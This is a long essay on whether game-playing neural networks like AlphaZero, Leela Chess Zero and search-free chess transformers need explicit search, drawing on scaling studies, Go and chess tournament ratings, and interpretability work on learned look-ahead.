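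Human working memory has nearly the opposite strengths. It holds very few items, but an item can be a threat, a goal or a rule such as "keep giving check" that the player can apply to positions that have not come up yet. This saves effort, but a defence that fails in 39 branches may work in the fortieth because a pawn stands on a different square, and a player who has already ruled it out will miss that.

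Older chess programs used the killer-move heuristic to carry a little information between branches. When a reply refutes one move, the program stores the reply and tries it early against other moves at the same depth. If White threatens checkmate and Black makes an irrelevant pawn move, the mating move refutes it, and the program then tries that mating move first against all the other irrelevant pawn moves. The heuristic changes only the order in which moves are examined, so a bad suggestion slows the search but does not change the result. It is a partial remedy because the program stores the move that worked but not the reason it worked. The program still has to make every pawn move and check the reply, whereas a person can dismiss all of them together for ignoring the threat.

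### The mutilated chessboard

A well-known puzzle illustrates the value of a general finding. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the remaining board?

The obvious approach is to try placing dominoes. On a four-by-four board with two opposite corners removed, a program that always covers the first open square, reading row by row, makes 33 placements before it runs out of possibilities. Three arrangements leave the same six squares open near the bottom, and a program that does not recognise the repetition works through those squares three times. The full-sized puzzle takes far more work. An intact chessboard has 12,988,816 coverings, which gives some idea of how many partial attempts a search may have to abandon. A computer can still get through them all, but a person with a pencil cannot,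 and the work grows exponentially with the size of the board.

Counting colours quickly shows that the covering is impossible. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing two white ones leaves 30 white squares and 32 black ones. Every domino covers one white square and one black square, wherever it lies. Thirty dominoes therefore cover all the white squares and leave two black ones, which no domino can cover together. The same argument works on a board with a million squares.

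AlphaZero's method would do poorly on this puzzle if its only moves were domino placements. Every completed attempt would fail, so every average would drift towards −1 and the search would have no basis for preferring one placement to another. These averages would, in a sense, be correct, since the puzzle has no solution. But a very hard puzzle that does have a solution would produce the same results until the first success, so the failures would not prove that this one is impossible.

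Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon's *In Search of Insight* (1990) examines how people solve the puzzle. Participants typically began by trying to cover the board and needed hints before they gave up that approach. The study used four versions of the board, which were a blank grid, one with ordinary colours, one with the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, and one with "bread" and "butter". People did best with "bread" and "butter", which draw attention to the pairing of neighbouring squares, and worst with the blank grid. They also did better if they looked for what stayed the same across failed attempts, such as the two leftover squares always having the same colour.

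Simon had proposed the heuristic search hypothesis with Newell fifteen years earlier, and he did not regard these results as a counterexample to it. He and Kaplan concluded that people first search among domino placements and then search among possible descriptions of the problem. The possible descriptions are far too numerous to try at random, so people rely on cues, hints, prior knowledge and the habit of noticing what does not change.

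### When "search" covers everything

Kaplan and Simon's reply is testable if they specify beforehand which descriptions a person will consider, how the person produces them and what makes one look promising. They can then predict which changes to the puzzle will help. The four boards tested such a prediction. The results are weaker evidence for search than the finding about failed attempts, because someone who thinks insight comes from sudden recognition would also expect a conspicuous pairing to help. The finding about failed attempts identifies a procedure that people used to reach the new description.

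Without such details, the reply is very hard to refute. After any thought leads to a solution, we can always imagine a set of alternatives that includes it. If "search" means any process that moves from a problem to a solution, as Newell and Simon's broad definition nearly allows, then deliberation is search by definition, and we learn nothing about how to build a machine that deliberates.

Even in its testable form, the reply defends Newell and Simon's hypothesis but not AlphaZero's design. AlphaZero searches among moves in a description of the game that its programmers chose. To search among descriptions, it would need a way to generate them and a way to evaluate each one before it led to a solution. It learned to evaluate unfinished chess games from the results of millions of finished ones, and it is not obvious what comparable results it could use to learn to evaluate half-formed ideas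 about dominoes.

### What a search like AlphaZero's may leave out

The cases so far suggest several parts of deliberation that AlphaZero's kind of search may lack, starting with the ability to change the representation. A search advocate can reply that this change is itself a search among descriptions, or that the network may supply the right description before the search begins. A single layer can compare the two colours by adding 1 for every black square and subtracting 1 for every white one. A network trained on many damaged boards, some coverable and some not, could plausibly learn this sum and classify a new board without searching, but a person can find the idea while working on one board.

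Critics also propose reasoning from constraints as a part of deliberation that goes beyond search. *Reasoning is not search* cites a standard textbook on the success of constraint-solving algorithms, but most of these algorithms also search. When a branch fails, many modern logic solvers work out which combination of choices caused the failure and record a rule that forbids it in every branch. Search can therefore carry general findings from one branch to another, although AlphaZero's does not. But recording rules does not remove the need for a good description of the problem. In 2001, the mathematicians Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved that in resolution, the system of logic behind these solvers, any proof that the mutilated chessboard cannot be covered with dominoes must grow exponentially with the width of the board. A solver that works only from the usual description, with one yes-or-no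 variable for each possible domino placement, cannot avoid this growth, however well it chooses its branches.

Deliberation also involves choosing what to think about. AlphaZero's selection rule determines which line of play to extend. The chess player in the LessWrong essay could also attend to the clock or drop one plan and look for another. Search advocates answer that each of these mental steps can be treated as a move, with a policy trained to choose among them. Byrnes similarly says that people learn from experience which thoughts are worth having, much as they learn which actions are worth taking. If choosing a thought required a search of its own, that search would also have to choose its thoughts, so some thoughts must eventually be chosen by quick habit. That fits a network with search quite well. Training such a policy is difficult because a thought may prove useful only hours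 later, and it is hard to tell which thought helped.

Deliberation may also involve building the model that is searched. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess, but nobody gives a person the rules for fitting a book into a bag. The advocate can point to MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learned to predict the consequences of moves and then searched with those predictions. But MuZero formed its model of a game over a long period of training. In Byrnes's example, a person takes a few seconds to combine existing knowledge of books and bags into a model of this particular bag, and may use it only once.

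### Learning while thinking

Since 2020, Byrnes has mostly developed the part of his argument about changes to stored knowledge. He wrote in the comments in 2020 that inventing a new gadget might take 500 insights, many of which depend on earlier ones, and that people have to put an insight into permanent memory before they can build on it effectively. In a 2025 exchange with Branwen and others, he said he did not think general intelligence required tree search at all, but he did think it required some process that changes the system's weights as it works, just as adults learn during a project.

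*Sharp Left Turn discourse* (2025), another essay by Byrnes, names three things that have to occur together: generating ideas, selecting among them and accumulating the results without a fixed end point. He claimed that no publicly available AI model at the time had all three to any significant degree. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau", because they might keep improving in many ways, as chess engines do. He still expected them to be weaker than people in some ways, especially on work unlike anything in their training data. He also admitted that their progress would probably have surprised him.

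Byrnes described a thought experiment in the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). A language model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it, then given several linear algebra textbooks to read while it answers difficult questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it will fail. A sentence about row operations on a matrix is gibberish to a reader who knows neither term, and writing notes does not change the model's weights. For each word it produces, the model has to interpret the books and its own notes afresh, in a fixed number of layers. A human student might need months, but her brain would change as she studied, and the gibberish would gradually become readable. Byrnes adds that sending the student's notes back to her earlier self would not help much, because a textbook is already a set of notes from someone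 who understands the subject.

A commenter agreed that current models would fail this test but thought that later ones might pass, because training could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, notice when one fails and try another. The commenter added that the internal results a model keeps from earlier text might serve the same purpose as changed weights. Byrnes replied that the model's notes would only make the textbook longer. He does not believe that any text could explain eigenvectors quickly enough to a model that has never encountered a matrix. He said nobody had run the experiment, so his prediction rests on his reading of how language models behave on unfamiliar subjects.

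*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives reasons for and against thinking that models need to change their weights to learn. Models that can consult very long texts and have good tools for finding the right passage may not need to, just as aeroplanes don't need to flap their wings. But learning from a text probably works by recombining and adapting representations that the model already has, so it would fall short on problems that require new ones.

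Byrnes also uses a chess example. Suppose engineers train AlphaZero to a rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and then give another network a complete record of how it improved. Byrnes is confident that the second network, with its weights frozen, could not continue the improvement to 3500. His opponent in the exchange eventually said that a future system could, if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed.

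AlphaZero changes its weights, but only in training. A search advocate can reply that expert iteration already supplies the missing part, and that engineers only have to keep the loop running while the system works on a problem. Byrnes accepts self-play with tree search as one possible way to update the weights. But that loop depends on a reliable result, such as a win at chess. Mathematicians developed linear algebra without any program to check their proofs, and had to judge for themselves whether a half-formed concept was worth keeping.

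## How much search adds, and how much of it a network can learn

The third view is that training can make explicit search unnecessary. On this view, tree search gets good moves out of an imperfect network, and a better network would find the same moves in one forward pass. Gwern Branwen defended this position in the comments on Byrnes's essay *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, which used AlphaZero's tree search as an example of information processing that a neural network could do only with an exorbitant amount of computation.

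Branwen replied that the network already accounts for almost all of the program's strength. He thought search mostly corrects the occasional move that looks best until the program looks a few moves ahead. He said that extra simulations bring steeply diminishing returns, and that researchers had already built networks, such as TreeQN, that construct and evaluate a small tree within their own layers. He was willing to bet that a larger version of MuZero, playing from its policy alone, could match anything MuZero does with search. He estimated that this would take ten to a thousand times as much computation.

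Another commenter answered that this was Branwen's interpretation and that the evidence did not show it. The commenter said that DeepMind had not tested MuZero on chess or full-sized Go without search, and that AlphaGo Zero's network had not been very strong on its own. But Byrnes added a note thanking Branwen and narrowed his claim from the limits of neural networks in general to the limits of any one network design.

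### Early measurements in Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports a tournament that included two forms of the finished AlphaGo Zero. One searched for five seconds per move and reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The other played the network's most probable move without searching and reached 3,055.

If two players' ratings differ by d points, the weaker one's expected score per game is

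1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A player rated 200 points below an opponent has about a 24% chance of winning. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network without search would win about one game in 211,000. Nobody played enough games to observe that rate. It is calculated from ratings that depend partly on games against other programs in the tournament, but it is safe to say that the network alone had no practical chance.

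Even without search, the same network was still a strong Go player. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 with its search running on 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's network without search has an expected score of about 37% against that program. Branwen and his critic could therefore both cite this tournament in support of their views.

The tournament cannot show whether the network or the search contributes more, because the value of each depends on the other. In a separate experiment, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained four network designs on the same games and gave each one AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing the older type of layers with residual blocks added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more, partly because one network runs faster than two. Improving the network while keeping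 the search therefore added about 1,200 points, and adding the search to a finished network added 2,130, but these gains are not shares of a total.

Hamrick and colleagues tested modified versions of MuZero on control tasks, Atari games and nine-by-nine Go to see what search contributes (*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2020). MuZero's search supplies the improved move probabilities that the policy learns to imitate, chooses the actions that produce the training data, and chooses actions after training. In most environments, search helped most in the first two roles, both in training. Shallow searches usually did as well as deep ones, except on the hardest reasoning tasks, and planning only two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go.

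Hamrick and colleagues also tested the finished programs in situations that differed from their training. Searching during these tests helped only slightly, and only when the learned model was very accurate. MuZero looks several steps ahead by applying its learned model repeatedly (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019), so an error in an early step affects every later one.

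These results fit Branwen's view that a little look-ahead captures most of the benefit. But Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning. If a task hardly needs planning, removing the planner gives little evidence about tasks that do. Branwen's critic also read the Go results as showing that MuZero without search played worse than a program of strong amateur level, even on the small board.

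### Trading training for search

Andy Jones measured how much training it takes to make up for less search. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), he trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, varying the size of the board and the amount of computation. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises the result, a program's rating r rises with the logarithm of its training computation C:

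r = a + b · log C

Each tenfold increase in training therefore adds the same number of Elo points. The coefficient b stays the same across board sizes, but larger boards need more computation to reach a given level. Neumann and Gros later found similar curves for Connect Four and Pentago, another game of making lines.

Jones's tentative explanation is that each player in effect has a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its computation, and whoever picks the better strategy wins. If the quality of the strategies is random, a player with m of them holds the best one with probability m/(m + n) against a player with n. Although play in Hex is complicated, each player's chance of winning would then equal its share of the total computation, so a player with twice its opponent's computation would win two-thirds of games.

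The measured rate at which training can replace search bears on Branwen's bet. As it is usually stated, a program with ten times as much training can play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. Jones was surprised that one could replace the other so easily, because he had thought of computation during play as much less demanding than training. He explained that a search has to solve only the position on the board, whereas training has to cover every position that might arise.

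At this rate, a network would need an estimated 300 times as much training for a single forward pass to replace the 800 simulations per move that AlphaZero used in training (log 800 / log 15 ≈ 2.47, and 10^2.47 ≈ 300). That is within Branwen's range. But in its matches AlphaZero could examine nearly five million positions per move, and replacing all of those would take about 500,000 times as much training, far above that range.

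Neither estimate is reliable, because a small error in the rate compounds over several tenfold steps. If ten times the training replaced only five times the search, replacing 800 simulations would take about 14,000 times the training instead of 300. Jones thought the smoothness of his curves could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. His programs also learned from much smaller searches, of 64 nodes, and were rated relative to perfect play, according to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses some of his data. A program near perfect play gains little from more training or more search, so the two may look interchangeable there. Chess and Go have no known perfect player to rate programs against.

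The exchange rate can also change when engineers find better training methods. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, said in Dwarkesh's interview *Eric Jang* that the open-source program KataGo had cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go player by a factor of 40. He was not certain how KataGo compares in strength with DeepMind's programs. An improvement of that size would reduce a 300-fold increase in training to less than eightfold. Jang took up the AlphaGo project partly because he found it mysterious that a network of about ten layers could amortise such a deep search.

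Neumann and Gros's *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) gives another reason why the early ratings may understate what a network can do alone. It compares the sizes of AlphaGo Zero's and AlphaZero's networks with the sizes that worked best in Connect Four and Pentago. If the same pattern holds in Go and chess, DeepMind could have got stronger players from the same training by using networks up to 100 times larger. Neumann and Gros warn that it may not hold, because Go and chess are much larger games and work differently. They also point out that a designer might still choose a small network for its speed, since a program that searches has to evaluate thousands of positions before its time runs out. A program that evaluates only one position could use a larger, slower network, but experimenters who switch off AlphaZero's search are testing the one its designers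 built for use with search.

### Chess without a search tree

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess network to play without search. They took ten million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken one processor 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict these evaluations. The largest version had 16 layers and 270 million adjustable weights, about ten times as many as AlphaZero's network.

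The transformer receives a position s and one possible move a. It divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bins and gives a probability P for each bin z, according to how likely Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances is to fall there. The program averages over the bins to get an expected value,

Q(s,a) = Σ z · P(z | s,a)

and plays the legal move with the highest Q. It does not look at any reply from the opponent. The network could not have done this by remembering positions, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that is not in the training data. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the researchers' puzzle test appeared there, and the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles.

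In blitz games against people on Lichess, the transformer earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level on that site. Against other programs, it earned only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost games, whereas programs play on, which gives the transformer time to spoil its advantage. The two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. The transformer also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may punish more reliably.

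Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among engines, using 2299 as the transformer's reference rating. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it, with three ways of choosing a move. Two of these were "policy", which plays the network's most probable move after one forward pass, and "value", which evaluates the position after each legal move and chooses the best.

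| Program | Policy | Value | With tree search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | – | – | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | – | – | 2935 |

A search of just 400 simulations added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Leela's policy alone would be expected to score about 4% against the same network with search. The transformer, rated 2299, was 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data, so it would be expected to score about 9% against that version.

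A larger network might close this gap. Going from 9 million weights to 136 million added 234 points in the tournament, and roughly doubling the network from there added 40. If every further doubling also added 40, the transformer would need about ten more to equal its teacher, making it about a thousand times larger, at the top of Branwen's range. But each rating has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the gain per doubling was already shrinking. Adding layers without adding weights stopped helping at about 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues think that closing the gap may require changes to the network's design.

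Critics object that none of this is really chess without search, first because the transformer learned to imitate judgements that a search engine spent the equivalent of 24 years producing. This is true, and Ruoss and colleagues say openly that they set out to distil a search algorithm into a network. The finished program still has to judge new positions without running that algorithm, so the objection does not weaken their claim about play. But it does rule out the stronger claim that a network could have learned to play this well if nobody had ever searched.

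The critics also argue that comparing all the legal moves is itself a search, one move deep. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) likewise describes the method as a one-move lookup. The objection fits the "value" column of the table exactly, because there ordinary program code makes each move and the network evaluates the resulting board. It fits the transformer less well, because the transformer receives the present board and the name of a move and must work out the consequences within its own layers, although it does so about 30 times per turn.

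AlphaZero's value method was 215 points stronger than its policy, and Leela's was 126 points stronger. These gaps give an estimate of how much comparing moves adds, though they also reflect differences between each network's two outputs. A one-move search therefore accounts for some of the playing strength in this kind of system, but far from all of it.

In a further exception, which gets less attention, a search engine sometimes helped the transformer win from strong positions it had reached without search. When several moves all appeared to win easily, the transformer often switched between plans, because its training labels gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, however long it took. Ruoss and colleagues therefore ran Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish also evaluated them as winning, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest.

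### Stronger networks since 2024

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) answered the objection about comparing moves by building a network that plays better in a single pass. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer treats the board largely as a line of squares, so opposite corners are as far apart as possible, even though a bishop can cross between them in one move. Chessformer represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns which squares are relevant to one another in the current position. For example, one part of the network attends to many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly to the kings' movements near the end.

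Monroe and colleagues trained a version of Chessformer with 191 million weights on games that Leela played against itself, searching 600 nodes per move. They rated it on the same scale as the earlier transformer, whose rating they fixed at 2299. Chessformer reached 2374 with one forward pass per turn and 2466 when it compared the values of all legal moves, with margins of error of about 37 points. The single pass took 7.6 billion arithmetic operations, while the earlier transformer needed an estimated 427 billion to choose a move. A network can therefore play at this level without even a one-move search.

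Chessformer's rating of 2466 is almost the same as the 2470 that AlphaZero reached with 400 simulations. This suggests that a better network has replaced a modest search by an older one, but the close match is only weak evidence because the ratings come from separate tournaments. A convolutional Leela network was rated 2292 by its policy alone in the earlier tournament, while one in the Chessformer tournament was rated 2096. These may be different networks, but the gap suggests that comparisons between the tournaments could be off by as much as 200 points.

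Even an error that large would leave Chessformer below modern engines that search. Adding 200 points to its best rating gives 2666, compared with 2858 for Leela and 2935 for Stockfish 16 in the earlier tournament. Those engines have also improved. Monroe and colleagues cite a gain of about 46 points between Stockfish 16 and 17, and they improved Leela by putting Chessformer into its search. In 2,000-game matches at three speeds, Leela was more than 100 points stronger with the new network than with an older convolutional network of similar size. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks later won three Top Chess Engine Championship events, beating Stockfish in the final of one.

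The same change of network was worth 278 points when both networks played by policy alone. Search appears to have hidden some of the older network's weaknesses, as one would expect from Branwen's account of blind spots, although frequent draws between strong engines also narrow their rating differences. Better networks have not made search redundant, and the chess programmers who had the stronger network still used it with search in tournaments.

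Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a Chessformer network further without using search. They argue that training a network to imitate a search prepares it poorly for playing without one. The network learned to predict how often a search visited each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. Its training positions also came from games between players that searched, and it reaches different positions when it plays without search.

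They had the network play against itself, using only single forward passes, and adjusted it after each move. Suppose it moves from position s to position s′, and v is the network's estimate of the score, between 0 and 1, for the player whose turn it is. The benefit of the move is

A = [1 − v(s′)] − v(s)

The value of s′ is subtracted from 1 because the opponent moves next. Training makes a move more probable when A is positive and less probable when it is negative. Left to itself, this process soon settles on a few favourite moves and stops trying the rest. In one run, the network came to play a single four-move opening sequence 99.9% of the time. To prevent this, Miłosz and colleagues added a penalty,

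β · Σ π₀(a) · log [ π₀(a) / π(a) ]

where π₀ is the original network's probability for each move, π is the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original network gave a move 20% and the new one gives it 0.1%, that move adds 1.06 to the sum. The new network therefore has to keep every move that the original considered promising.

The table shows several runs of 2,000 training steps each. The "uniform" penalty pushes the network to spread its probability over all legal moves, including bad ones. For the last row, Miłosz and colleagues trained the network on puzzle solutions instead of self-play.

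| Further training | All puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Change in Elo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 93.85% | 60.01% | 0 |
| Self-play, original-network penalty, varied randomness | 94.87% | 62.67% | +11.7 |
| Self-play, original-network penalty, fixed randomness | 94.72% | 62.21% | +16.6 |
| Self-play, uniform penalty, varied randomness | 94.90% | 62.30% | −5.8 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.80% | 67.95% | −258.0 |

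The gains in strength are small, with margins of error of about 8 points. Miłosz and colleagues warn that the +16.6 is probably slightly too high because it is the best of many runs. The network with that rating scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original.

The network in the last row, which was trained only on puzzles, became by far the best at solving new ones but then scored 22% against the network it started from. Someone solving a puzzle knows that a decisive move exists, but most positions in a game contain none, and a player who keeps looking for one will damage a sound position. Miłosz and colleagues give the more general explanation that the puzzles did not resemble the positions the network reaches in its own games. High puzzle scores are therefore weak evidence that a network has replaced search. The 270-million-weight transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with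 search (95.4% against 95.6%) but was 171 points weaker in the tournament.

Miłosz and colleagues also dispute the label "grandmaster" for these networks. The label is based on online blitz ratings, which are higher than ordinary tournament ratings for players of the same strength, and nobody has tested the networks in slow games. People have only a few seconds to deliberate in blitz, so a network that beats them at that speed has mostly outplayed their intuition. The 2895 rating is therefore weak evidence that it could match them when they have two hours to think.

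### Search in training and search during play

Search can improve a network during training and choose moves when the finished program plays. Branwen's bet concerns the second use. The evidence supports him to the extent that a trained network can replace a fixed amount of search during play. Jones could substitute training for search in Hex, and Chessformer without tree search plays about as well as AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

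But in every comparison, a network with search easily beat the same network without it. Search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and 440 to Leela's network, even when that network could already compare all its legal moves. A better network plays better both with and without search. A network alone may therefore be enough for someone who needs a program of a given strength, but the strongest programs still need search.

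The gap also grows with the length of the forced sequence. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Chessformer network on positions with a forced checkmate, and it solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. A search can check a forced mate exactly by trying every reply, so search remains most valuable where a long sequence has to be right at every step.

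There is much less evidence that engineers can remove search from training. All of the strongest networks here learned from a search. AlphaGo Zero imitated searches of 1,600 simulations, Chessformer imitated searches of 600 nodes, and the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues imitated Stockfish. Hamrick and colleagues also found search more useful during learning than afterwards. A search gives the network a better target at every move, whereas wins and losses alone don't show which of a hundred moves led to the result. Dwarkesh makes the same comparison when introducing his interview with Jang.

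Miłosz and colleagues trained a network by self-play without search, which improved it mainly by promoting moves it had already ranked second or third. The original network chose wrongly in 6,840 of the puzzle positions. Of these, the new network solved none of the 390 where the original had given the solution a probability below 5%, and about 41% of those where it had given the solution more than 30%. Self-play without search can reinforce a move only after the network plays it, and a network seldom plays moves to which it gives a low probability. AlphaZero's search counters this with an exploration bonus.

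This experiment was short, and its penalty deliberately kept the network close to where it had started. Longer training with a different way of exploring might discover more. REINFORCE also trained Hex networks without search, though less efficiently than expert iteration. Enough computation might therefore replace search in training as well, but neither experiment shows how much computation would replace a given amount of search. Jones's exchange rate does not apply, because it comes from programs that all used a 64-node search throughout training.

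## Looking ahead inside the network, and the limits of fixed depth

A chess network can play well in a single forward pass, but its rating does not show how it finds its moves. It may have learned to work out future moves within its layers, which is part of what a search does. Or it may look only at the current position and apply a huge number of learned patterns, such as the value of a knight that attacks two pieces at once.

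These views lead to different predictions. If the network looks ahead, its activations should encode specific later moves, and altering that information should change the move it plays now. It should also keep much of its strength in unfamiliar positions, because the consequences of a move follow from the rules. If it only recognises patterns, altering information about a future move should have no special effect, and it should play worse once the patterns no longer fit. Good puzzle scores are consistent with both views, so researchers have had to look inside the networks.

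### A move two turns ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its search. The version studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Like Chessformer, it keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each square, and every layer updates them. This lets researchers examine what the network stores about a given square.

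They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, choosing ones that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. Does the network represent the rook on h4 while still choosing the knight move?

Activation patching tests whether the numbers on a square affect the answer:

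1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece missing. The researchers chose alterations that changed the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations on one square with those from the altered position.
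4. Let the remaining layers run and see how far the probability of the correct move falls.

Jenner and colleagues measured the fall in log odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging other square in each puzzle reduced them by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%. This comparison excluded the altered square and the first move's destination.

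Attention heads carry information between positions in a transformer, which here are the squares of the board. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, ablating the single weight for that pair of squares (setting it to zero) reduced the log odds by over 1.5. Ablating it generally did far more damage than ablating the head's other 4,095 weights together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network probably has other routes as well.

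Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to work out what the piece would do after it arrived.

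The third technique, probing, trains a small model to read a fact from the activations. Given the first move, the probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights. A probe can find information that the network never uses, but the patching and ablation results make that unlikely here.

This is good evidence that the network does not respond only to the present arrangement of pieces. But the experiments used puzzles that seemed likely to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The experiments also followed only one line of play, whereas a search compares several.

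*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer and competing lines. The probes could still find a little information about the seventh move. The head in layer 12 handled the fifth and seventh moves in much the same way as the third, which suggests a general mechanism rather than a separate one for each distance. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each leading to a different follow-up. Disrupting the follow-up to one move often made the network more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if it compared the two lines.

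Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. But pattern matching that applies to moves at several distances into the future and affects the present choice is already part of what people mean by look-ahead. The experiments do not show whether the network can extend this to a line of any length, as a search can.

### Parallel lines and a missed checkmate

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained simpler components to reproduce each layer's output using a small number of active "features". Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". They then suppressed features one at a time to trace which ones contributed to each candidate move.

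The network processes candidate moves largely in parallel, whereas AlphaZero's search examines positions one after another. On average, the 100 most influential features for the network's best move and the 100 for its second choice overlapped by 7% (shared features divided by all features in either set). The overlap fell to 1.6% when the network strongly favored one move.

In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Yet its features contained much of the relevant information. Some represented the White bishop's support of h7, and another marked the squares that Black's rook defended. When Lin and colleagues copied the rook feature to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%.

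The network underrated the mating move because of a white pawn on g2 that had nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the move's probability to 91.7%, and suppressing the single feature that detected it had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues attribute the error to defensive features that made the network's play too cautious. That explanation is based on one position, and some of their labels for tactical features were right only about 70% of the time. The error itself is clear, and a search that tried the queen move would immediately detect checkmate from the rules, without using the network.

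In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found many cases in which the network reaches the right move at an intermediate layer and then switches to another. They used a method called the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and converts an intermediate layer's activations into move probabilities. The policy after layer 11 had a rating of 1117 when played as a separate program, compared with 2268 for the full network. The lower rating probably understates the earlier layers, since the network was trained to choose a move only from its last layer.

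Selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues yielded 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 "forgotten" ones, in which some intermediate layer favored the correct move but the final output did not. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles, where a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

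Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change of move to a learned preference for safety, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved.

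The test supports their explanation, but less specifically than the 71.7% suggests. With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment did more than recover answers the network had already found. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so a network that plays riskier moves will solve more puzzles for that reason too.

Search corrects most of these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses to produce training data, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's own value output was higher after the correct move than after the move the policy had chosen. Looking at the resulting positions therefore adds information that the policy did not use, even though the same network evaluates them.

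### Positions unlike the training games

If a network works out consequences, it should handle positions that its training games could not have contained. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-weight transformer to predict Stockfish's best move. They first removed from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on those positions, on shuffled starting positions and on some artificial ones. The program did not prevent the network from choosing illegal moves.

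| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
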